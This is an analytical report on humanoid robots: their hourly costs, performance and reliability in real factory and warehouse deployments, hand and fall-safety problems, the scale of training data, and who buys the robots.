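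The cost per hour also depends on how many hours the robot works. With a single shift, the purchase and integration costs per hour would double, and the total for the $35,000 robot would rise to about $11.40 an hour. If the robot lasted three years instead of five, but its replacement could use the same installation, the total would rise by about $1.20 an hour. The robots ordered from Agility, at over $300,000 each, would cost at least $15 an hour over 20,000 hours, though that price may already include some of the integration and repairs.

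On the same assumptions, buying a $25,000 robot and replacing its hands would cost $2.08 an hour, which is already more than Roland Berger's $2 figure before adding integration or supervision. An $8,200 robot working at half a person's speed could do an hour's human work for about $2, but only if it needed no integration and one person could supervise a hundred robots.

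## Can humanoid robots do paid work well enough?

Humanoid robots can now do a few simple factory jobs at close to a worker's speed if the job hardly varies. At most sites they are slower than people, and makers rarely publish how often the robots fail or need help. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time at each step would fail about 40% of 50-step tasks. Their hands remain a weak point, and large walking robots mostly work apart from people because they could fall on someone.

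### Results from factories and warehouses

Robot makers supply most published performance figures. An exception is Yicai's *速度不及人工、成本高于机械臂，3C代工厂为何重押人形机器人？* (2026), which describes a reporter's visit to Longcheer, a Chinese company that makes phones and tablets for other brands. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives company results for PIABOT Robotics and Aitu, which makes automated sewing equipment. Aitu's chief executive estimated its robots' speed in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

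For the American sites, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes BMW on Figure AI's newest robot, and Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* covers the previous model. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) collects the figures for Agility's walking robot, Digit, at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO.

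| Robot and site | Task | Output | Speed | Success | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, BMW, South Carolina (2026) | Sorting car parts into trolleys | – | slower than a worker | – | BMW |
| 8 AgiBot G2s, Longcheer, Nanchang (June 2026) | Putting tablets through test machines | 17,625 tablets in 64 hours | 9–11 seconds each; worker 9 | 99.99% | mainly Longcheer |
| PIABOT robot, electronics factory (2026) | – | 2,283 tasks in 8 hours | about 12.6 seconds each | no errors | PIABOT |
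| PIABOT robot, seat-belt line (2026) | Tapping holes in aluminium parts | – | 12.9 seconds at best; worker 18 | – | PIABOT |
| Aitu robots, Chinese garment factories (2026) | Separating and placing fabric | – | 20–30% of a worker's efficiency | 97% of pieces separated | Aitu |
| 3 Digits, GXO, Georgia (since June 2024) | Moving totes (plastic boxes) onto conveyors | over 100,000 totes | – | about 98% | GXO, Agility |
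| 2 Figure 02s, BMW, South Carolina (2025) | Loading sheet metal for welding | over 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | – | – | Figure |

Longcheer's case is the most detailed. The G2, a two-armed robot on wheels, takes tablets off one conveyor, places them in test machines and moves them to another conveyor. Eight robots took over the work of eight people. The customer's schedule requires a tablet every 11.25 seconds, and the robots' cycle is fast enough to meet it. Over the 64 hours, the line averaged one tablet every 13 seconds, or 86% of the required pace. The robots may not have caused the shortfall, because the line normally delivers only about 3,000 tablets a day.

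The robots still do less than the workers did. A worker ran seven test machines at once, but the robot that Yicai's reporter watched was connected to four. People also have to swap the robots' batteries, which last about four hours. Longcheer already tests with ordinary robot arms on its phone lines, and they are faster than the humanoids. Longcheer and AgiBot needed nearly ten months to get the humanoids to this standard. The 99.99% success rate would mean about two failures in the whole run, but Yicai doesn't give a source for it.

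PIABOT made no errors in a shift of 2,283 tasks, but its error rate could still be as high as 0.13%, or about three errors in another shift of the same length. This limit comes from a common statistical rule that when n trials produce no errors, the upper limit for the error rate is 3/n, with 95% confidence. The seat-belt result is the only one in the table that beats a worker. If the robot kept up its best time, it would finish about 40% more parts an hour.

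Aitu estimates that its robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with the speed its chief executive gave. Longcheer's ordinary workers mostly earn 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a month. At a quarter of a worker's output, a robot would save about 1,600 yuan a month in wages, or 29,000 yuan over 18 months. Working three shifts a day would raise the total to 88,000 yuan (about $12,700). The supplier puts the cost of building a working wheeled humanoid at 150,000 yuan, well above that total. For Aitu's estimate to hold, the robot would have to be faster or much cheaper, or labour costs would have to be higher. Aitu's results also apply to only one product category and fabric type.

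### BMW, GXO and Tesla

Figure set three targets for its 2025 trial at BMW. The robot had to load three metal parts within 37 seconds, as part of an 84-second cycle. It had to place all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and it had to work each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) noted that Figure released no results for these targets.

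Figure reports that its robots loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which is roughly 72 parts, or 24 cycles, an hour. The target of 84 seconds per cycle would allow 43 cycles an hour, so the average pace was about 56% of the target. Waiting for the welding line may explain some of the difference. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. Figure describes six months of daily running, so the two robots probably took turns.

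The current job at BMW is harder. According to Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026), the robot picks parts lying at varying angles in their containers, puts each in the correct slot of a cart and then pulls the cart. Figure published no speed or success rate. Ulrich Wieland, head of logistics at the BMW plant, told the New York Times in August that the robots were slower than people but improving quickly.

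At GXO, Digit lifts totes from small mobile robots onto conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). Neither GXO nor Agility has published an hourly rate. The work began in June 2024, according to Koetsier's *Agility’s First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* (2026). Over the 28 months to October 2026, 100,000 totes would be about 165 per weekday, or 55 for each of the three robots. A person moving one tote a minute would finish 165 in less than three hours. The number of robots may have changed and the total may be out of date, but even three times as many totes would be about one person's daily work at that pace.

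Agility says its Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours in total across nine customer sites. Brooks reports that a single older robot, a one-armed Sawyer made by his former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours, more than half that total, when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025. Sawyer had no legs and did not move around, so it had fewer ways to fail.

Even the number of robots at a site can be uncertain. The German parts maker Schaeffler said in July 2026 that three Digits worked in its American plants, while Agility's October presentation listed eight. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports that Tesla has never published a production count for Optimus and treats claims of more than a thousand Optimus robots on Tesla's production lines as unconfirmed.

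### Why 99% may not be enough

Many jobs consist of a series of steps, and one failure can ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

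This calculation is too pessimistic for a robot that notices and corrects its mistakes. If it can fix nine out of ten failures, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and a 50-step task succeeds 95% of the time. A robot can pick up a dropped box and try again, but it can't undo some errors, such as cracking a screen.

Robots also struggle with long tasks in practice. Ai Wen, a project director at AgiBot, told Yicai that robots can reach a 100% success rate on a single task but have much lower rates on long, complex ones. Electronics factories need an overall success rate of at least 99.5%.

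Household tasks are harder still because homes vary so much. In 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence showed that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though not every time. A team adapted the same model to win that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest with 50 long household tasks in simulation. The team scored only 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Models may have improved considerably since then.

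Public demonstrations can make robots seem more capable than they are. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that companies showed videos of robots handling objects on their own, but that people remotely controlled any robot that handled objects in front of an audience. The companies' plans for customers' homes also relied on remote operators. Brooks also said that the robots had not demonstrated any practical work. That claim was already too strong given the BMW trial, and it is harder to defend after Longcheer.

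### How many interventions could a buyer accept?

An intervention is any time a person has to pause, reset or help a robot. The acceptable number of interventions depends on the robot's cost, its speed and how long each intervention takes. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives Agility's planned prices for its next model, Digit 5. Renting one would cost $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for installation, or $535,000 over five years. Buying one would cost $400,000 over the same period, including software and maintenance.

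Suppose, as in the earlier estimate of hourly costs, that labour costs $30 an hour and that a robot on two shifts a day works 20,000 hours in five years. An intervention that takes a worker five minutes would then cost $2.50, and a rented Digit would cost $26.75 an hour, or $214 per eight-hour shift. A worker costs $240 per shift, so if the robot did as much work, the buyer would have $26 left, enough for ten interventions. The table gives the break-even number of interventions per eight-hour shift for this and other cases. A dash means the robot would lose money even with no interventions.

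| Contract and hours | At a worker's speed | At three quarters | At half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, two shifts a day | 10 | – | – |
| Bought, two shifts a day | 32 | 8 | – |
| Rented, 20 hours every day | 49 | 25 | 1 |
| Bought, 20 hours every day | 61 | 37 | 13 |

Speed and working hours matter more than a small change in reliability. UBTech has said that companies would buy robots with half a worker's output, but at these prices a half-speed Digit would have to run almost around the clock to break even. That is possible in theory, because the battery in Agility's Digit 5 lasts 90 minutes and recharges in nine. To make a profit, a buyer would need to keep interventions below the limits in the table.

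The success rate a buyer needs also depends on how often the task repeats. A robot that handles a tablet every 11 seconds gets through about 2,600 in a shift, so keeping interventions to ten per shift would require a success rate of 99.6%, close to the electronics industry's minimum. A robot with an 84-second cycle makes only about 340 attempts, so 97% would be enough. If a person had to deal with every error, Digit's 98% success rate at GXO would mean ten interventions for every 500 totes.

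The calculation assumes that a failure delays only the robot, but on a production line it could also stop everyone else. If 50 people had to wait five minutes, the lost labour would cost $125. One such stop per shift would wipe out the savings in every case in the table except the bought robot that works at full speed for 20 hours a day. Figure's target of no interventions therefore made sense for a welding line, but its accuracy target was less strict. A ten-hour shift has about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so 99% accuracy would still allow about four bad loads, which the robot would have to correct without human help.

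### What makes hands difficult

A robot hand needs many joints in a small space. Each joint needs a motor strong enough to grip, yet small motors produce little force and overheat easily. Designers often put the motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with cables, which can stretch and wear. At BMW, Figure's robots failed most often in the forearm. Figure blamed tightly packed parts, heat and the need for the wrist to move in three directions. For Figure 03, the company removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist.

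More joints also mean more parts that can break. If each joint had a 99% chance of lasting a year, a hand with 20 joints would have an 82% chance of going a year without a joint failure, and a pair of hands would have a 67% chance. Roland Berger found that advanced hands last less than a year in heavy use, which suggests that real joints fail more often than that.

Controlling force is also difficult. To separate two pieces of fabric, a robot has to press hard enough to grip the top one but not so hard that it pulls the cloth out of shape. A motor's electric current roughly indicates how hard a finger is pressing, but friction in the gears can hide small changes in force. Fingertip sensors measure contact more directly, but they wear from rubbing against objects all day. A human hand has roughly 17,000 touch receptors in skin that repairs itself.

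Driving a screw takes more skill than it appears. Tan Dapeng, a mechanical engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, told 潮新闻 that a robot must first line up the threads, and that experienced mechanics adjust the angle by hand when a nut is slightly out of specification. Brooks notes that most demonstrations show a robot slowly pinching an object between two fingers. People can also pick up objects they can't see, or hold several small objects in one hand while moving them around.

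Simple grippers avoid much of this complexity, but each one suits fewer jobs. Aitu's robot uses a clamp to pick up fabric and needs different hands for different sewing tasks. This can work in a factory if the robot stays at one station. A robot meant for dozens of household tasks would have to change tools constantly or have a much better hand.

### Why walking robots are dangerous when they fall

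A walking robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, so it can topple if it loses power or makes a mistake. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) lists the new Digit at 5 feet 11 inches and 284 pounds, or about 1.8 metres and 129 kg. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,140 joules (129 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.9 m), as much as a 10 kg weight dropped from nearly 12 metres.

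Smaller robots are much safer. A robot that weighs 35 kg and stands 1.3 metres tall would release about 220 joules, less than a fifth as much. Brooks thinks the danger rises even faster with weight, roughly with its cube. But light robots can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed, although care at home is one of the main arguments for humanoids.

Emergency stops are a particular problem for robots that balance. Safety standards require industrial robots to have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but pressing it on a balancing robot could cause the fall it is supposed to prevent. Rethink Robotics had a milder version of this problem, since its robots' arms could have dropped onto someone, and it designed a circuit that turned the unpowered motors into brakes. According to Brooks, nobody has yet invented an equivalent for walking robots. A robot could lower itself to the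 floor before switching off, but this takes time and may not work if the balance system has failed.

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, suits machines that are safe once their motors stop. ISO revised it in 2025 and by then had begun drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. Until buyers have such a standard, they can keep people out of the robot's work area. Koetsier writes that most working humanoids have operated this way. The separation takes up floor space and rules out jobs where people and robots share a workbench.

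Agility designed Digit 5 to work without a safety cage. Its sensors detect people nearby, lights and sounds show what it is about to do, and a separate controller supervises safety. These measures should make dangerous contact less likely, but they would not keep the robot upright after a sudden loss of power. Agility plans to let the first customers use Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how safely it works among people.

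Wheels avoid most of the problem. A robot with a wide wheeled base and a heavy battery near the floor stays upright without power, as long as it doesn't lean too far or lift too much. Its arms can still hit someone, but engineers have long experience limiting that risk. Wheels can't climb stairs or step over obstacles, which is their main disadvantage. Factory floors are usually flat, though, and Sterling Anderson, General Motors' product chief, has said that hands are useful there but "it's not clear that legs are". Brooks expects many future humanoids to have wheels.

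### The case for rapid improvement

Optimists can point to clear progress since 2024. Digit began by moving plastic totes of a familiar shape. In 2025, Figure's robots loaded metal parts to within 5 millimetres of their target position, and a year later they were sorting loosely arranged parts and pulling a cart. Longcheer's robots went from a first trial to replacing workers at eight test stations in less than a year. GXO has seen enough improvement to extend Digit to two more warehouses in early 2027, although its chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids and expects to wait a couple more years for one.

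Robots also don't need human dexterity to be useful. A factory can give them one repetitive task at a time and leave the difficult ones to people. If software improves, the same robot may later take on a second task, which would spread its cost over more work. Even Brooks thinks the dexterity of deployed robots may improve markedly by 2036. The pace of improvement will depend partly on the supply of training data.

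The published results don't reliably show how fast humanoid robots are improving. Figure changed both the robot and the task between its two BMW projects, and Agility has not published yearly figures for totes per hour or interventions. Some trials have also had setbacks. 潮新闻 reported that the car maker Zeekr's humanoids went back to the laboratory for adjustment after training in the factory.

Durability will take longer to establish than speed. Some people in the industry told Yicai that a robot must run continuously for more than 10,000 hours before a factory can judge its stability and maintenance costs. At 20 hours a day, that would take about 500 days. Longcheer's robots had accumulated nearly 3,000 hours by late June 2026. If that total covers all eight robots, they had averaged less than 400 hours each.

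## Is there enough training data to make the robots skilled?

Robot makers have enough data to teach a robot some simple tasks well, but probably far too little for the general skill that the highest forecasts assume. One of the largest known collections holds about a million hours of recorded human movement. Estimates of what a general-purpose robot would need range from tens of millions of hours to a billion. In experiments, robots have improved steadily with more data, but each improvement of the same size has required roughly doubling the data.

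### Learning from demonstrations

Most new robot models learn by imitation. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, describes the usual procedure:

1. A person guides a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, often by teleoperation. Cameras record the scene while sensors record the position of each joint.
2. The model receives the images and joint positions from one moment and predicts the robot's next movements.
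3. A training program compares the prediction with the recorded movements and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word of a text. The internet has a vast supply of text, and the right answer is always the word that actually comes next. Online videos are less useful for training robots. A cooking video shows a hand opening a jar, but not the angle of each joint or how hard the fingers press. Robot companies therefore have to make most of their training data themselves.

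### Goldberg's 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. His paper *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares robot training data with the text and images used to train a large AI model. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view that text and those images. The largest robot data set reported at the time held about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot data set of the same size as the AI model's would take about 100,000 years.

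The calculation assumes that collection won't speed up, but it soon did. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that in November 2025 the robotics company had 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That pace would cut the wait from 100,000 years to about 1,700. A year later the chip company NVIDIA had a million hours, or 114 years, according to O’Shei's *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (2026). If the largest collection then doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in 2036.

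Goldberg counted recordings of robots, but these newer collections consist mostly or entirely of recordings of people. They close the gap only if robots can learn nearly as well from human movements as from their own.

The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model, and nobody knows whether that is true. Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, estimated that robots need up to 1 billion hours, or 114,000 years, of data, according to Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026). Tan also based the estimate on language models, so its close match with Goldberg's number is weak evidence for either. The founder of Mifeng, a Chinese data company, estimated 100 million hours but has a commercial interest in the shortage. Goldman Sachs has reported that the industry expects to need tens of millions of hours before sales scale up. The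 bank expects trials to last until 2029, which leaves about three years to collect the data.

Goldberg thinks that learning from data alone will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but that customers and investors may not wait. He proposes combining learning with "good old-fashioned engineering". A learned model might choose where to grip a parcel, for example, while conventional software calculates the joint angles and a path that avoids collisions. Engineers can test and repair each part separately. A robot built this way could be reliable enough to sell early, and its work would then supply the missing data. Goldberg's company sells such machines, so he has a financial interest in this approach.

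### Where the data come from

Teleoperation produces data that fit the robot exactly, but each stream of data needs its own robot and at least one operator. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimated the expense from press reports about AgiBot's data centre in Shanghai. One busy station recorded about 200 clips a day, or 36 minutes, but the centre's robots averaged only 6.6 minutes. Wages and wear on the robot would bring the cost of a usable hour to 740 to 890 yuan ($107 to $129) at the busy station and about 4,000 to 4,800 yuan ($580 to $700) at the average rate. Such data sell for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so some centres may be losing money on every hour they record.

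China had more than 50 humanoid data centres running or planned by the end of 2025 (Interact Analysis figures, cited in Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?*). One in Wuhan cost 200 million yuan ($29 million) to build (Emirates247, *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race*, 2026). The largest, in Beijing, has nearly 200 human instructors for 100 robots (Hou, *Domestic reboot*, 2026). People's Daily reported that each robot there produces about four hours of training data a day. That is far above AgiBot's rate, perhaps because the figure includes recordings that would fail inspection.

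Filming people requires no robot, so it can grow much faster. Rest of World reported that the Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years and eventually to involve 600,000 people. One woman earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour for wearing a camera while she does housework. An industry expert cited in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) estimates that each hour costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. The total is similar to the price of an hour of teleoperation. At that rate, JD.com's 10 million hours would cost 6 to 8 billion yuan, or roughly $1 billion.

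Generalist records people with "data hands", wearable pincers that capture small movements along with video, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Because the wearer uses a gripper instead of bare fingers, the movements should be easier to transfer to a robot.

Simulation is the cheapest way to add hours of training data. The American company Skild AI taught a robot to play football with more than 140 years of simulated play, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Handling objects is harder to simulate than running, because tiny errors in friction or shape can make a robot drop a glass. Goldman's analysts found that robots with 80% to 90% accuracy in simulation often fell below 50% in real settings, Wall Street Insights reported. Galbot trains its models mainly on simulated data and then adjusts them with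 a small amount of real data, according to China Daily's *Chinese startup Galbot accelerates humanoid robotics application* (2025).

Robots that already do paid work produce data as a by-product. Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. This data costs little extra to collect, but it covers only the jobs that robots can already do.

### What video leaves out

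Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. He writes that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record them. Telephone engineers, for example, had long known which parts of a sound a listener needs. No comparable technology exists for recording and replaying touch.

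Brooks's most vivid evidence comes from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. She eventually lit it, so sight and the remaining sensations can partly replace feeling in the fingertips, but a factory would rarely accept a worker that slow.

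Some 2026 results count against the strongest form of the argument. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at NVIDIA on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. The finished model received camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, but no touch readings. It still learned to separate one card from a deck, unscrew bottle caps and move liquid with a syringe, though not reliably. In a harder test with a single robot demonstration per bottle, it succeeded 55% of the time. A typical failure was an unstable grip after the cap came off, which touch sensors might help prevent.

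Several Chinese centres now record touch as well. Mugglehead lists touch, pressure and force feedback among their data, and The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* mentions grip force. MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) found that touch data remain scarce and that companies struggle to share data because their robots and software follow few common standards. A fair test of Brooks's argument would be to train the same model with and without touch readings and compare the results on unfamiliar objects. Neither EgoScale nor Generalist's published results include that comparison, so the value of touch data is still uncertain.

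### Does skill improve predictably with data?

In the most informative experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of their model on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, then gave each version the same robot demonstrations and tested it on the same dexterous tasks. The average score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The model's error in predicting human hand movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled.

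Four other projects found similar trends. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested real robots after training on up to 7,831 hours of human recordings. *Motus2* (2026) used video from paired cameras, which shows depth, and *λ₀* (2026) studied humanoids that walk and handle objects. Generalist measured its model's errors on 16 groups of tasks.

| Experiment | Training data compared | Result with more data |
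|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000–20,000 hours | Average task score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* | 0–7,831 hours | Success rate on four tasks rose at every step |
| *Motus2* | 2,000–20,000 hours | Prediction error fell steadily with each doubling |
| *λ₀* | 5–100% of its data | Prediction error fell steadily with each doubling |
| Generalist | parts of a 270,000-hour collection | Prediction error fell in all 16 groups |

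The evidence from real robots is more limited than it appears in the table. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* used 20 trials per task, so chance could explain a small difference between neighbouring steps. The other projects relied partly or wholly on prediction error, which is easier to measure than success. In EgoScale, prediction error and success were closely correlated, but across only five amounts of data.

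Extending these trends is risky. Zheng and colleagues fitted their prediction error, L, with this formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

The paper defines D as hours of data, but the formula then gives a negative error at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. Even then, the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, or between 0.8 million and 18 million allowing for rounding. The trend must therefore flatten before anyone collects the 100 million or 1 billion hours in the larger estimates. Generalist fitted a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage, as in Wright's law for prices. On that curve the error never reaches zero, but each doubling reduces it by less than the one before.

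Generalist trained its next model, GEN-1, on more than 500,000 hours of human recordings and about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), compared with 64% for the previous model and 19% for a model trained without the human recordings. It also packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without help, which puts its error rate on that task below about 0.17%. Its training data amounted to less than a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, so robots can become useful at some jobs long before they have that much data.

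More data can't fully explain the jump from 64% to 99%, because the collection had only about doubled. Generalist had also let the robots learn from practice and changed how the model runs. The company acknowledges that some other tasks fall short of 99% and that some jobs need even higher rates.

Unfamiliar surroundings remain a problem. A model trained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded in 92% of tests in tidy scenes but only 69% when the scenes varied at random, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026). Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea that such data could produce robots for arbitrary environments was still "very unproven".

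### What 50,000 robots could record

In theory, a fleet of 50,000 humanoids, slightly fewer than makers have shipped so far, could record 50,000 robot-years of data a year and close Goldberg's gap in two years. In practice, the robots would record much less. The table assumes 250 working days a year in every row except the first.

| How the robots work | Hours per robot per year | Fleet total | In years |
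|---|---|---|---|
| Without stopping | 8,760 | 438 million hours | 50,000 |
| Two eight-hour shifts | 4,000 | 200 million hours | 22,800 |
| At the Beijing centre's reported rate | 1,000 | 50 million hours | 5,700 |
| At the rate of AgiBot's busy station | 150 | 7.5 million hours | 860 |
| At AgiBot's average rate | 27.5 | 1.4 million hours | 160 |

The range is so wide mainly because a robot at work can record all day, while a data centre keeps only successful takes of chosen tasks. But a working robot mostly records repetition. A robot that loads tablets at Longcheer makes roughly the same movement 2,600 times in a shift, and the last thousand recordings add little new information. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which robots coped better with new situations as the number of settings and objects grew, while extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. Generalist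 likewise found that quality and variety matter more than volume. Ten thousand hours from a thousand homes could therefore be more useful for training than a million hours from one production line.

### When the loop would stall

Many high forecasts rely on the cycle Goldman describes, in which more robots produce more data, which makes the robots better. Waymo and Ambi show that this cycle can work for a single kind of job. Both started with machines that were good enough to use and had people ready to help when the machines got stuck.

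Few humanoids may yet be good enough to do the useful work that would generate more training data. Zhu Kai, who manages a Chinese data centre, told The Standard that fewer than 5% of the humanoids China shipped in the first half of 2026 could do practical production-line work, largely because they lacked good data. Zhu's business depends on that shortage, so the figure may be too low, but even if the true share were twice as high, most of the robots would have little useful work to learn from.

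The loop would also stall if the data stayed with each customer. Goldberg notes that industry saves little of the data its robots produce today. Some factory owners in Guangdong are reluctant to let workers wear cameras for fear of slowing production. Data made to one buyer's requirements can be hard to sell to another. New robot designs are less of an obstacle than they once seemed, since EgoScale's training also helped a Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands, after further training on some practice data from that robot.

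If each doubling of the data brings the same improvement, even a working loop slows down unless the fleet keeps growing. A fleet that adds 10 million hours of data a year can go from 10 million to 20 million in one year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four. If the fleet grew 80% a year, about what Morgan Stanley's 2035 forecast now requires, the data would double roughly every 14 months. At 22% a year, the rate at which the number of early industrial robots grew, doubling would take three and a half years. The loop therefore can't by itself justify a forecast of fast growth, because the robots keep improving quickly only if the fleet grows fast.

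Shipments are a poor sign of whether the loop is working, since data centres buy robots whether or not the resulting models improve. A better sign would be a steady fall in interventions per shift at customers' sites, particularly when a robot starts a new task.

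## Who would buy millions of humanoid robots?

Universities, laboratories, event companies and data centres buy most humanoids today, and perhaps one robot in ten does paid work. Sales of millions a year would have to come mainly from factories, warehouses and, later, homes. In the warehouse example below, a humanoid that works at half a person's speed pays for itself only where labour costs more than about $19 an hour. Chinese factory workers earn about a quarter of that, and Chinese customers buy more than three quarters of all humanoids, so saved wages can't explain most current sales.

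### Who buys them now

Unitree had to publish detailed sales figures when it applied for a stock market listing. According to its draft prospectus of May 2026, it built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. The last two figures differ because some customers had not yet accepted their robots by the end of the year.

Unitree told the stock exchange that research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, commercial uses such as demonstrations and displays 17.4%, and industrial uses 9% (Hernández Dalas, 2026, *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*).

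Guiding visitors around companies makes up roughly 50% to 70% of Unitree's "industrial" revenue, according to a passage from its filing quoted by Live in the Future, a small website. That would leave only 3% to 5% of humanoid revenue for manufacturing and inspection. If the same shares applied to the number of robots, about 140 to 235 of the 5,215 sold in 2025 went to factories and inspection sites. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* also describes most working humanoids as tour guides or brand displays.

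UBTech sells larger and more expensive robots, mostly for industry. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) reports that the company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for $118 million, or about $109,000 each including services. Its revenue from these robots rose from 38 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 590 million yuan ($85 million) in the first half of 2026, according to UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Education accounted for less than 4% of the 2026 figure and logistics for none. The rest came from a category called "other sector-tailored" products, which could include sales to car factories, exhibition halls and data collection centres.

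Rental companies also buy humanoids, which they hire out for dances, shop openings and trade fairs. Unitree warned investors that weakening demand for rented robots could affect manufacturers and lead to price cuts. New purchases can fall much faster than bookings, because a rental company with 50 robots doesn't need new ones if its bookings drop by 10%.

### How many do paid work?

Published figures on use give very different upper limits for productive deployment.

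| Source | Period | Robots that might do paid work | Of these, in factories, warehouses or inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | January–June 2026 | 37% of shipments | 18% |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | 31% of shipments | – |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | about 10% of production | – |
| Unitree | January–September 2025 | 9% of humanoid revenue | 3–5% |

The Counterpoint and IDC figures include pilots, robots that mainly attract attention and robots that record training data in shops. If between a quarter and half of the robots in Counterpoint's 37% do regular paid work, about 9% to 18% of shipped robots are in productive use. The Chinese data centre manager Zhu Kai put the share able to do practical production-line work below 5%, though he was not counting receptionists and guides. A range of 5% to 20% is therefore reasonable, or roughly 1,100 to 4,400 of the 22,000 robots Counterpoint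 counted for the first half of 2026.

Unitree can get its own robots at least as cheaply as any customer can, but it still relies mainly on outsourced workers to assemble its products. It is testing its AI models in its factory, yet its spending on outsourced workers rose to 68 million yuan in 2025, three and a half times as much as in 2024.

### Public money and related companies

Unitree relies little on direct subsidies. Government grants came to 17.7 million yuan in 2025, about 1% of revenue and 4.8% of pre-tax profit. Its sales are also spread across many customers. The five largest accounted for only 12% of revenue, and none was a related company.

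Public money reaches Unitree mostly through its customers. Chinese buyers provided 56% of the company's revenue in 2025. If research and education made up the same share of its humanoid sales in China as abroad, Chinese universities, schools and laboratories provided about 40% of all its humanoid revenue. Some of those laboratories belong to private technology companies, but many of the foreign universities are also publicly funded. A plausible guess is that public money pays for a third to a half of humanoids across the whole industry, because state-backed data centres also buy many robots.

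UBTech seems more exposed to public budgets. In the first half of 2024, it lost 74.1 million yuan on unpaid bills because government-related customers paid late, according to Quartr's *Ubtech Robotics Corp (9880) H1 2024 earnings summary*. The charge for such losses fell to 1.3 million yuan in the first half of 2025 but rose to 91.1 million a year later, or about 7% of revenue. Larger sales on credit may explain part of the increase.

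Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"* reports that UBTech has also built and now operates data collection centres in Wuxi, Sichuan and elsewhere. A robot sold to a centre its maker runs is weaker evidence of demand than one sold to an independent factory.

### What else could the buyer choose?

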